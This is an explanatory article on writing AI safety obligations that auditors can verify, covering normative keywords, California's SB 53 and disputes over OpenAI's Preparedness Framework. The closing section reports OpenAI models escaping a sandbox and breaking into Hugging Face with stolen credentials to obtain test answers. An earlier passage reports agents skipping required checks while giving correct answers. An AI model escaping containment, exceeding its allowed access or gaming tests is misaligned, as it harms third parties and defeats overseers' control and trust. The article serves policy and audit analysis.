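# Writing AI safety obligations that auditors can verify

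## How a written duty becomes an audit finding

AI safety obligations are written statements of what an AI company must do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. Legislatures write them into statutes, and companies write them into their own policies. An auditor, an outside party who examines evidence and reports a finding, may later have to establish whether a company met them. How much the auditor can establish depends heavily on the wording. Many obligations set their standard with words such as "adequate" or "appropriate", so an auditor can usually confirm that a company did something, but often cannot confirm that it did enough. Requirements engineering, the study of how to state what a system must do so that people can build and check it, has long dealt with the same difficulty.

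The following clause is invented, though its open words have close relatives in real statutes:

> The developer will conduct adequate red-teaming, with external review where appropriate, before deploying models that may pose significant risk.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. Deploying a model means making it available to others.

| Part | Words in the clause | What an auditor still has to settle |
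|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The developer" | Which company in a corporate group, and who inside it answers for the work |
| Verb | "will" | Whether the sentence binds the developer or describes its plans |
| Action | "conduct red-teaming" | Whether an automated run of stock prompts counts, or only attacks by specialists |
| Quality word | "adequate" | How much testing, by whom, and against which dangers |
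| Trigger | "before deploying models that may pose significant risk" | Which models fall under the duty |
| Exception | "where appropriate" | When the developer may go without external review |
| Reviewer | "external review" | Who qualifies, and how independent they must be |
| Evidence | (none) | Which records would show that the work took place |

A trigger is the condition that must hold before an obligation applies, and a quality word sets a standard without a way to measure it. "Where appropriate" works as an exception, because it lets the developer skip external review whenever somebody judges review inappropriate. The evidence row is empty because the clause mentions no report, log or sign-off, so a developer could comply fully and still have no record to show an auditor.

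### From the clause to an opinion

Suppose a developer with this clause in its policy releases a model on March 10. Five of its employees spent the last two weeks of February attacking the model and wrote a nine-page report, dated March 3. Nobody outside the company has read it. A manager explained in a memo that outside review would add nothing because the new model differs little from the previous one. In June an auditor comes to check whether the developer complied with the clause. She has to set a criterion, gather evidence, compare the two and issue an opinion.

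The criterion is the yardstick against which she will compare the evidence. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that a system must jointly satisfy to count as compliant with a law or standard. The conditions must also allow the auditor to form "an unambiguous opinion" from evidence that she can obtain during the audit. For the example clause, a first attempt might run as follows. If the model may pose significant risk, then:

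- (a) the developer red-teamed it;
- (b) the red-teaming was adequate;
- (c) the red-teaming ended before deployment; and
- (d) an external reviewer examined it, unless review was not appropriate.

An auditor can check (c) from two dates, and can check (a) with little trouble if everyone agrees on what red-teaming is. The rest are not yet criteria in Lam and colleagues' sense, because nobody can observe whether they hold until someone writes down how much testing is adequate, what makes a risk significant and when review is appropriate.

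All four conditions apply only when the clause's opening "if" is satisfied. If the developer concludes that its model poses no significant risk, the clause requires no testing, and an auditor who accepts that conclusion has nothing left to examine. Similarly, if the auditor lets the manager who wrote the memo decide what "appropriate" means, the auditor will always find condition (d) satisfied.

Lam and colleagues describe two ways of obtaining evidence. Under direct assessment, the auditor performs the tests, which here would mean attacking the model herself. Under indirect verification, the developer does the testing and submits documents, and the auditor judges their quality. They base their own procedure on indirect verification because it is more efficient and because, they argue, auditors who run tests themselves may lack the distance to judge those tests impartially. They grant that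 direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. When a clause has no evidence requirement, however, an auditor using indirect verification can examine only the records that the developer happened to keep, in this case nine pages and a memo.

Two auditors could now compare the same nine pages with the same clause and reach opposite opinions. One takes "adequate" to mean that people with relevant skills attacked the model and wrote up what they found, so her opinion is that the developer complied. The other takes it to mean that the testers covered every severe risk named in the developer's policy. The policy names biological weapons and the report contains nothing about them, so his opinion is that the developer did not comply. Both read the evidence correctly but disagree about what "adequate" means, so further inquiry into what happened in February would not settle their disagreement.

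An audit has to settle such a disagreement. According to Lam and colleagues, a risk assessment may end in a list of concerns, but an audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. They also observed that most proposed rules gave auditors little guidance on procedure and left them to devise their own. They warned that audit quality would vary as a result, and that auditors might face liability for false assurance.

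They propose a standardized set of criteria that anyone can read. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want a standardized process, but one that lets auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of merely validating an approach the company selected. Neither proposal lets the company under audit decide what the open-ended words in a duty mean.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and verifiability

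Wording can make an obligation hard to audit in more than one way, and the fix depends on the problem. Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. For example, "external review" could mean that outsiders read the developer's red-teaming report or that they attack the model themselves. Either reading is workable, so the drafter can fix the ambiguity by choosing one.

A vague wording has a single reading but no clear boundary between what meets it and what does not. Most people understand "significant risk" in much the same way, and would agree that it includes a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent but not one that can only sort holiday photographs. An auditor could defend either answer for a model that saves a trained chemist a few hours of reading. Similarly, a developer that did no red-teaming has clearly not done "adequate red-teaming", but most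 large developers probably fall in the middle of the range, where the wording does not settle the answer.

An obligation is verifiable when competent people given the same evidence would agree on whether the company met it. Precise wording helps but does not guarantee this. For example, "Testers will make at least 1,000 attempts to break each model" is precise, but if nobody logs the attempts, an auditor cannot tell 1,000 from 600. If the sentence adds "and will keep a time-stamped record of each attempt", two auditors who count the entries should agree.

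### Compliance and adequacy

A company could satisfy that sentence with a thousand careless attempts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates checking whether a company kept its commitments from checking whether those commitments were good enough. In a compliance review, an independent outside party assesses whether a company adheres to its own safety framework, the document in which an AI developer describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control those risks. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" for these voluntary checks because an audit tends to be more formal, to offer a higher level of assurance and, in the case of a compliance audit, to concern a legal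 obligation.

The division between compliance and adequacy review works well for the sentence about 1,000 attempts. A compliance reviewer counts the log entries, and an adequacy reviewer asks whether 1,000 is a sensible number and whether the attempts were any good. The division fails for the example clause, which requires "adequate" red-teaming, because the compliance reviewer has to judge whether the red-teaming was good enough, and that is the adequacy reviewer's question. A reviewer who lacks the mandate or expertise to judge that may well check only that some red-teaming occurred. The published result would then be a finding of compliance, which outsiders could easily mistake for a finding of safety. Homewood and colleagues list measurement difficulties among the obstacles to compliance reviews, and a false sense of security among the dangers of an inaccurate review.

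Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing ("frontier" refers to the most capable systems) as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

### Where these duties appear

Clauses like the example appear most often in companies' own safety frameworks. According to Homewood and colleagues, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published one by May 2025. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had also committed to commissioning compliance reviews. These commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke one mainly risked damage to its reputation.

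California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

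The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of third parties to assess that risk, and the review of the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment. The statute does not set the thresholds or define adequacy. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans and simply required developers to explain what they do.

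A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A developer that promised 1,000 logged attempts and made 600 would have little defense, but if it had promised only adequate red-teaming, the Attorney General would have to prove that the red-teaming was inadequate. SB 53 therefore gives companies some reason to make vague commitments. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance works against that incentive, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

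Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and because lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. According to the report, one of California's choices in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

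California may take some of that choice away from companies. In November 2026 the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not law. The same announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also describes two recently signed bills. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

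New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to publish and follow the same kind of framework, and to describe "in detail" how they handle each matter. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. An office within the Department of Financial Services may also make rules to implement the act, which could define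 some of its open-ended terms.

The corresponding document in the European Union is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to signatories that build the most capable models. They commit to writing and following a safety framework, and the chapter also has rules on outside evaluators.

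None of these state laws has yet led to an audit of a framework, but Illinois will require audits from January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Each such developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer has "substantially complied". Lam and colleagues found in 2024 that compliance audits of AI had no such agreed standards. Unless the field agrees on some before 2028, the first Illinois auditors will have to decide what a framework's open-ended terms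 require and how far a developer can fall short of them and still pass.

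## The verb and the actor: shall, should, will and may

"The developer will conduct adequate red-teaming" can be a promise or a statement of a plan. If the developer does no testing, an auditor who reads the sentence as a promise will find a breach, but one who reads it as a plan will find only that the plan changed. Standards organizations have long dealt with this problem by giving a few verbs, called normative keywords, fixed meanings that show how binding a statement is.

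### Two systems of keywords

One system comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards in numbered documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119, defines the keywords. MUST, SHALL and REQUIRED all mark an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks something that a reader may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, after understanding and carefully weighing the consequences. MAY marks an item as optional.

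SHOULD is therefore stronger than it sounds. Under the policy "The developer SHOULD red-team each model", a developer could skip the testing and still comply, but only after weighing the consequences. An auditor could ask for evidence that the developer weighed them, although RFC 2119 does not require a written record.

Bradner noted that authors often capitalize the keywords, which left readers unsure what a lowercase "must" meant. Leiba (2017) settled the question in an update, RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*. Only the capitalized words carry the defined meanings, and lowercase ones keep their ordinary sense. Leiba added that a text can be binding without any of the keywords.

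The other system is set out in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), the joint drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Clause 7 assigns "shall" to requirements, "should" to recommendations, "may" to permissions and "can" to possibilities and capabilities. The Directives define a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria" that anyone claiming conformity must meet without deviation. "Shall conduct adequate red-teaming" is therefore not a proper requirement, even though it uses "shall", because the Directives forbid phrases such as "of adequate strength" as subjective.

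Drafters may use only the verb forms in the tables. Menzies (2021) listed this restriction among the main changes in the 2021 edition. The same edition dropped negative permissions because they are ambiguous. For example, "The developer may not release the model" could forbid the release or leave the developer free to hold the model back. The 2021 edition still appears to be the latest. The catalogue of DIN, Germany's standards body, lists ISO/IEC (2021) as current, and the new edition Rossi (2026) announced for July 2026 is of Part 1, which covers procedure.

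RFC 2119 and the ISO/IEC drafting rules define "must" differently. In RFC 2119 it means the same as "shall". The ISO/IEC rules forbid that use and reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national building code. Suppose a safety framework contains the sentence "Every model must pass a biological weapons evaluation before release". Under RFC 2119 the sentence creates a duty if "must" is in capitals, but under the ISO/IEC rules it reports a duty that another authority has already imposed, and an auditor would have to look for that authority.

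| Verb | Meaning for Bradner, in capitals | Meaning for ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Absolute requirement | Requirement |
| must | Absolute requirement | Constraint from outside the document |
| should | Do it unless there are valid, carefully weighed reasons not to | Recommendation |
| may | Truly optional | Permission |
| can | Not defined | Possibility or capability |
| will | Not defined | Not defined |
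| aim to, expect to, strive to | Not defined | Not defined |

Verbs from the bottom rows matter most for company policies, because companies tend to write about themselves in the first person and the future tense. "We will" may still be binding, given Leiba's point that binding text need not contain keywords. "We aim to test every model" gives an auditor much less to check, because almost any sign of effort would satisfy it. "We expect to test every model" states only a belief, which could have been sincere even if the company never tested anything. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so the verb partly determines how much of the framework the state can enforce with fines.

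A company that prefers "will" can keep using it. Bradner asks authors to include a standard sentence near the beginning of their document stating how readers should interpret the keywords. A safety framework could open with a similar sentence, such as "In this document, 'will' marks an obligation and 'aim to' marks a goal."

### OpenAI's framework on a scale from allow to demand

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, tried to measure how binding OpenAI's April 2025 framework is. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object makes possible and for whom. Their scale runs from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand", with "discourage" and "refuse" for things the object hinders. They treat "demand" and "refuse" as the strongest grades because people cannot work around them.

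They first compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk. By their scoring, it demands evaluation in none of them, requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. They then scored individual clauses as they apply to the chief executive (or a designee), an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation.

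Their case is partly about the chief executive's power inside the company. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, controls the resources for carrying out the framework and can reject the group's recommendations. The chief executive was also one of the leaders of the committee overseeing those decisions. They also argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

The PDF argument would rule out demands in any voluntary policy, because nothing physically stops people from ignoring a document. OpenAI could have replaced every "will strive to" with "shall" and received the same grade, so the absence of demands would tell an auditor nothing about OpenAI's drafting. Coggins and colleagues also apply the argument inconsistently. They score one clause, which lets the chief executive decide without the advisory group, as "refusing" the group any power to block decisions,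 but by the same argument a document could not refuse anything either. They also do not report whether a second person scoring the same clauses would have reached the same grades.

The points about power do not depend on the PDF argument and remain serious, but the ISO/IEC approach works better for judging the wording. ISO/IEC state that a standard does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, although a law or contract can. They still distinguish requirements from recommendations, because anyone who claims to conform must have met the requirements. By the same test, a clause in a safety framework is a requirement if the company could not ignore it and still truthfully claim to have followed the framework.

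| Clause in OpenAI's framework | Grade from Coggins and colleagues | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership "can approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations | Allows rejection, requests accountability to the board committee | Nothing in the approving or rejecting |
| The board "may reverse a decision" where necessary | Requests intervention | Nothing, if "may" is a permission |
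| The advisory group "will strive to" recommend measures that disrupt as little as possible | Requests such measures | Making no effort |
| The board's committee "will be given visibility into processes" | Requests oversight | Keeping the committee in the dark |

The last three clauses all have the grade "requests", but OpenAI could clearly breach one of them and could never breach another. Whether a clause can be breached matters more to an auditor than its grade.

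The test also identifies a firm condition elsewhere in the framework. If another developer releases a dangerous system, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, "but only if" it publicly acknowledges doing so and meets several other conditions. Coggins and colleagues cite this clause as making OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous capabilities, which fairly describes its purpose. But the ISO/IEC tables list "only … is permitted" as an equivalent of "shall", and a secret adjustment would breach the clause.

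Enforcement has also changed since Coggins and colleagues did their analysis. SB 53 has taken effect, adding an outside penalty of the kind they found missing. But it does not turn a permission into a duty, so the board could let every decision stand without breaching a provision that it "may reverse" them.

### When people ignore a MUST

A strong, well-defined verb does not guarantee compliance, even where outsiders can test for it. *MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE* (Kosek, Blöcher and colleagues, 2020) examined the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules computers follow to exchange most of the internet's data. A draft update of the standard contained 119 numbered requirements, 69 of them MUSTs. Most of the MUSTs governed a machine's internal bookkeeping, which outsiders cannot observe. The researchers therefore built eight tests of behavior visible from outside, seven of them based on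 numbered MUSTs.

They first tested six TCP implementations in the laboratory. Only Linux and lwIP passed every test. Windows and macOS failed one test each, and uIP, a small implementation for embedded devices, crashed when it received data marked as urgent.

In August 2019 they ran the tests from a university network against 3.7 million internet addresses, about 12% of which they could not reach. They drew the addresses from content delivery networks (companies that host copies of websites close to users), from a list of popular websites and from a scan of the wider internet. These are the shares of reachable machines that failed four of the tests:

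| What the machine had to do | Content delivery networks | Popular websites | Wider internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject data with a wrong checksum, a number that reveals corruption | 0.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Acknowledge data marked as urgent | 0.3% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Respond normally to an unknown option | 0.03% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Keep to the maximum segment size that the other side sets | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

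The test with no numbered MUST behind it checked whether machines ignore flags that the standard reserves for future use. The draft said they "must", but in lowercase and without a number, so under Leiba's rule the word had only its ordinary meaning. Between 2.2% and 6.7% of machines appeared to fail, depending on the source of the addresses. Kosek and colleagues found that a legitimate Linux setting could produce the same symptom, so these rates overstate the problem. When they counted only machines that did not answer an opening message carrying the flag, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 1.8%. They raised the missing formal MUST with the IETF because it could lead programmers to build machines that behave differently.

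Most machines did what the standard required, but TCP is about the most favorable setting a drafter could hope for. Anyone can run the tests, each test has a defined pass condition, and a machine that fails may lose connections. Programmers still had reasons to skip some requirements, because checking a checksum takes computing time and the standard discourages new applications from using the urgent mechanism. Kosek and colleagues recommended dropping the obligation to support that mechanism. Their study cannot show how much the word MUST contributed, because they did not compare these rates with compliance for a SHOULD. An AI company's promises about internal testing are harder to check from outside, like the many MUSTs the researchers had to leave out.

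Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, came closer to isolating the effect of the keywords, but they tested AI agents rather than companies. The agents were language models that carried out written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, by calling software tools. In early experiments, adding MUST, SHOULD and MAY to the procedures produced a negligible improvement, for which they give no figures. A rewrite that also specified the tool for each step, the thresholds for decisions and what to do in edge cases raised the success rate of the model DeepSeek V3.2 from 61% to 83% across 12 types of business task. Adding information about the tools to the original procedures raised it by less than one percentage point.

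As a side effect of the improved instructions, the share of DeepSeek's correct answers that it reached with fewer than half of the expected tool calls rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. In one set of tasks, on verifying business customers, four models each reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without the prescribed checks, even though they had the full rewritten procedure. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the models had followed the procedure.

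Schabert and Peters then had a server release each step of the procedure only after it received a record of the previous one. The share of correct answers given without the checks fell to between 0% and 8% on the same tasks. Part of that drop follows from the design, because an agent could not see later steps until it had reported on the current one.

These numbers do not carry over to safety frameworks, because a company has lawyers and commercial interests that a language model lacks. They do suggest that drafters should settle the thresholds, edge cases and records first, and expect little from changing the verb alone.

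### Who has to act

A duty also needs somebody to perform it. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's committee "will be given visibility into processes", but the phrase leaves out who must provide it. If the committee heard nothing for six months, the fault could lie with the chief executive, the advisory group or the staff who write the reports. The rest of the sentence lets the committee require reports from OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that leadership is responsible but doesn't assign it the duty.

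The passive voice makes this omission easy because a passive sentence is grammatically complete without an actor. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a software requirement that begins "If the settings are changed". The active version, "If an administrator changes the settings", has to name the actor. Several guides to requirements engineering advise against the passive for this reason, but researchers have rarely tested whether it causes harm.

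Henning Femmer and two colleagues published the first controlled experiment on the question in 2014. They asked 15 university students to draw a diagram of each of seven one-sentence software requirements, showing the actors, the objects and the links between them. Seven students worked from active sentences and eight from passive ones. Across all seven diagrams, students in the active group missed an average of 4.1 links, against 7.9 in the passive group. The passive group also missed more actors (1.0 against 0.4) and more objects (2.0 against 1.3), but those differences were not statistically significant. The clearest effect was therefore on links, although the passive is usually criticized for hiding actors.

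With so few participants, one group may have contained better modelers. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a Bayesian model, a statistical method that expresses the size of an effect as a range of probabilities. Their model accounted for each participant's skill and experience, the difficulty of each sentence, and the fact that anyone who forgets an object will probably forget the links attached to it. The effect of the passive became smaller and much less certain. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect as more missing links in about 34% of cases, fewer in 17% and no difference in 48%.

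They also recalculated the size of the original effect. Femmer and his colleagues had added up each participant's errors across all seven diagrams and reported an effect of 0.75, on a scale from 0 (the two groups' results overlap completely) to 1 (no overlap). Comparing the diagrams one by one gives 0.35, a medium effect.

A later experiment gave each of its 25 participants, most of them from industry, both active and passive sentences, so that differences in skill mattered less. The passive led to more missing links in about 45% of cases, fewer in 25% and no difference in 30%. The two experiments' percentages rest on different statistical assumptions, so the rise from 34% to 45% does not show that the effect was larger the second time. Both experiments suggest that the passive has a modest disadvantage, though it often makes no difference.

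The car industry offers even weaker evidence against the passive voice. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues describe a study in which experts in the field judged individual requirements and found passive ones mostly unproblematic, because the surrounding text usually supplied what the sentence left out.

These results do not justify a flat ban on the passive, and a ban would not ensure that obligations name who must act. In OpenAI's framework, members of the advisory group "are appointed by the OpenAI Leadership", so it is clear who appoints them even though the verb is passive. "We will test every model" is active but doesn't assign the work to anyone in particular. A better drafting rule is that every obligation has to name the role that carries it out, whether the verb is active or passive.

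The rule may matter more for safety frameworks than the experiments suggest. When a software requirement doesn't name the actor, it is often "the system", and a reader who guesses that will usually be right. A safety framework divides work among executives, advisers and a board, some of whom are supposed to check the others, so a reader who guesses wrong could assign a task to the person who is meant to supervise it. None of these studies tested readers on that kind of text.

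To follow the rule, the drafter would replace "The developer will" in the example clause with something like "The head of model testing shall" and add who takes over when the post is vacant. The auditor arriving in June would then know whom to ask for the records.

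## When the duty applies: triggers, exceptions and amendments

Even an obligation with a firm verb and a named actor requires nothing until its trigger is met. The developer in the example clause could avoid testing by deciding that its model posed no significant risk. Companies can usually avoid a duty less openly, because an unclear trigger, an exception or a well-timed amendment can also keep it from applying.

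### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes it as the first model OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and, above it, Critical. For each level, a table lists the capability that defines it, the harm that could follow and the safeguards OpenAI will require.

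The safeguards for High cybersecurity include a requirement for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Internal deployment means use inside the company.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of launching the model without these safeguards and thereby breaching SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI had already conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needs the safeguards in internal use. It wrote that it had meant that the safeguards "are needed when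 High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". Long-range autonomy is the framework's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed to complete a cyberattack.

The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the framework's column on harm, where OpenAI wrote that a model with both abilities could evade the company's controls and undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

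OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the clause, since the safeguards exist to prevent a harm that the framework ties to autonomy, but the text favors the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column already includes one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so the drafters could easily have added autonomy there. The framework's appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If the duty covered only autonomous models, OpenAI could not use that claim for any model under the duty. However, the same appendix prints its claim about value alignment twice, and such careless drafting weakens this argument.

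Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release.

For a model in large-scale internal deployment, the two readings work out as follows:

| High cyber capability | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards on OpenAI's reading |
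|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Required | Required |
| Yes | No | Required | Not required |
| No | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| No | No | Not required | Not required |

The readings differ only for a model that has High cyber capability and lacks long-range autonomy. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model.

An auditor would have trouble confirming either half of that description. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI therefore could not rule High out and treated the model as High to be safe. The evidence on autonomy was thinner. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson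 told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the capability on these substitutes and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Other results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours. In OpenAI's simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. None of these tests has a pass mark for long-range autonomy, so an auditor with every result would still not know whether to write "yes" or "no" in the table.

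OpenAI also treated two uncertain capabilities in opposite ways. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because tests had not shown any. If it had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied on either reading. The framework has no general rule for a capability that OpenAI can neither confirm nor rule out, so the company decided for itself whether the duty applied, much as some employers have decided whether New York City's law on hiring software covers them.

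In practice, the two readings differ on who bears the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the duty by showing that the model lacked autonomy. To show this, it would have needed the long-range autonomy evaluations specified in the appendix, but it did not have robust ones. On OpenAI's reading, the lack of robust evaluations released it from the duty. OpenAI also could not easily have relied on its other safeguards. It acknowledged in the system card that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

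The accusation also requires large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI, because a release to customers does not trigger the clause. The system card describes monitoring of internal Codex use across the company, which suggests that many employees were using the model, but the framework does not define "large-scale".

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the clause appears to have followed. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it would not excuse a failure to comply.

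### The "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* retells OpenAI's account. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials and other methods to break into its systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

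According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Several experts thought the break-in met this description, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading pointed to Critical, but he saw room for dispute because "all severity levels" might require an exploit that gives deep control of an operating system.

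That phrase matters less than it seems. It belongs only to the part of the threshold about exploits, so a model that could carry out new kinds of attack would be Critical however minor the flaws it used. The incident left other words open too:

| Words in the threshold | What the incident showed |
|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | At least one, in the package service |
| "of all severity levels" | Unclear, for Johnston's reason |
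| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Systems at two companies; how many count as hardened or critical is arguable |
| "without human intervention" | No person directed the break-in, though staff had set up the hacking test |
| "novel strategies" | Depends on whether a new combination of familiar techniques is novel |
| "only a high level desired goal" | The models were trying to pass a test, and chose the target themselves |

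OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models had reached Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review and a technical report. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, partly answers the question. It states that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High rather than Critical, and that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical but had played no part in the break-in. It gives no separate rating for the research model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model, so OpenAI had evidently not given the research model that rating.

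OpenAI promised that if a model was rated Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition only requires OpenAI to write the safeguards down, not to put them in place. Elsewhere the framework goes further and requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, but its appendix sets out safeguards and controls only for High.

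OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and suspended many activities involving Astra until they met new security rules. Other work on Astra continued under those rules. To decide whether OpenAI kept its promise, an auditor would need a dated copy of the Critical standard. If the standard existed when OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical, work could continue, provided that the safeguards were in place. If the standard did not yet exist, and if "cannot rule out" triggers the duty, all of the work should have stopped.

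The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and Johnston argued that a model that had hacked for days clearly had long-range autonomy. If he is right, both readings require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could still argue that a hacking test of a research model does not count as large-scale internal deployment.

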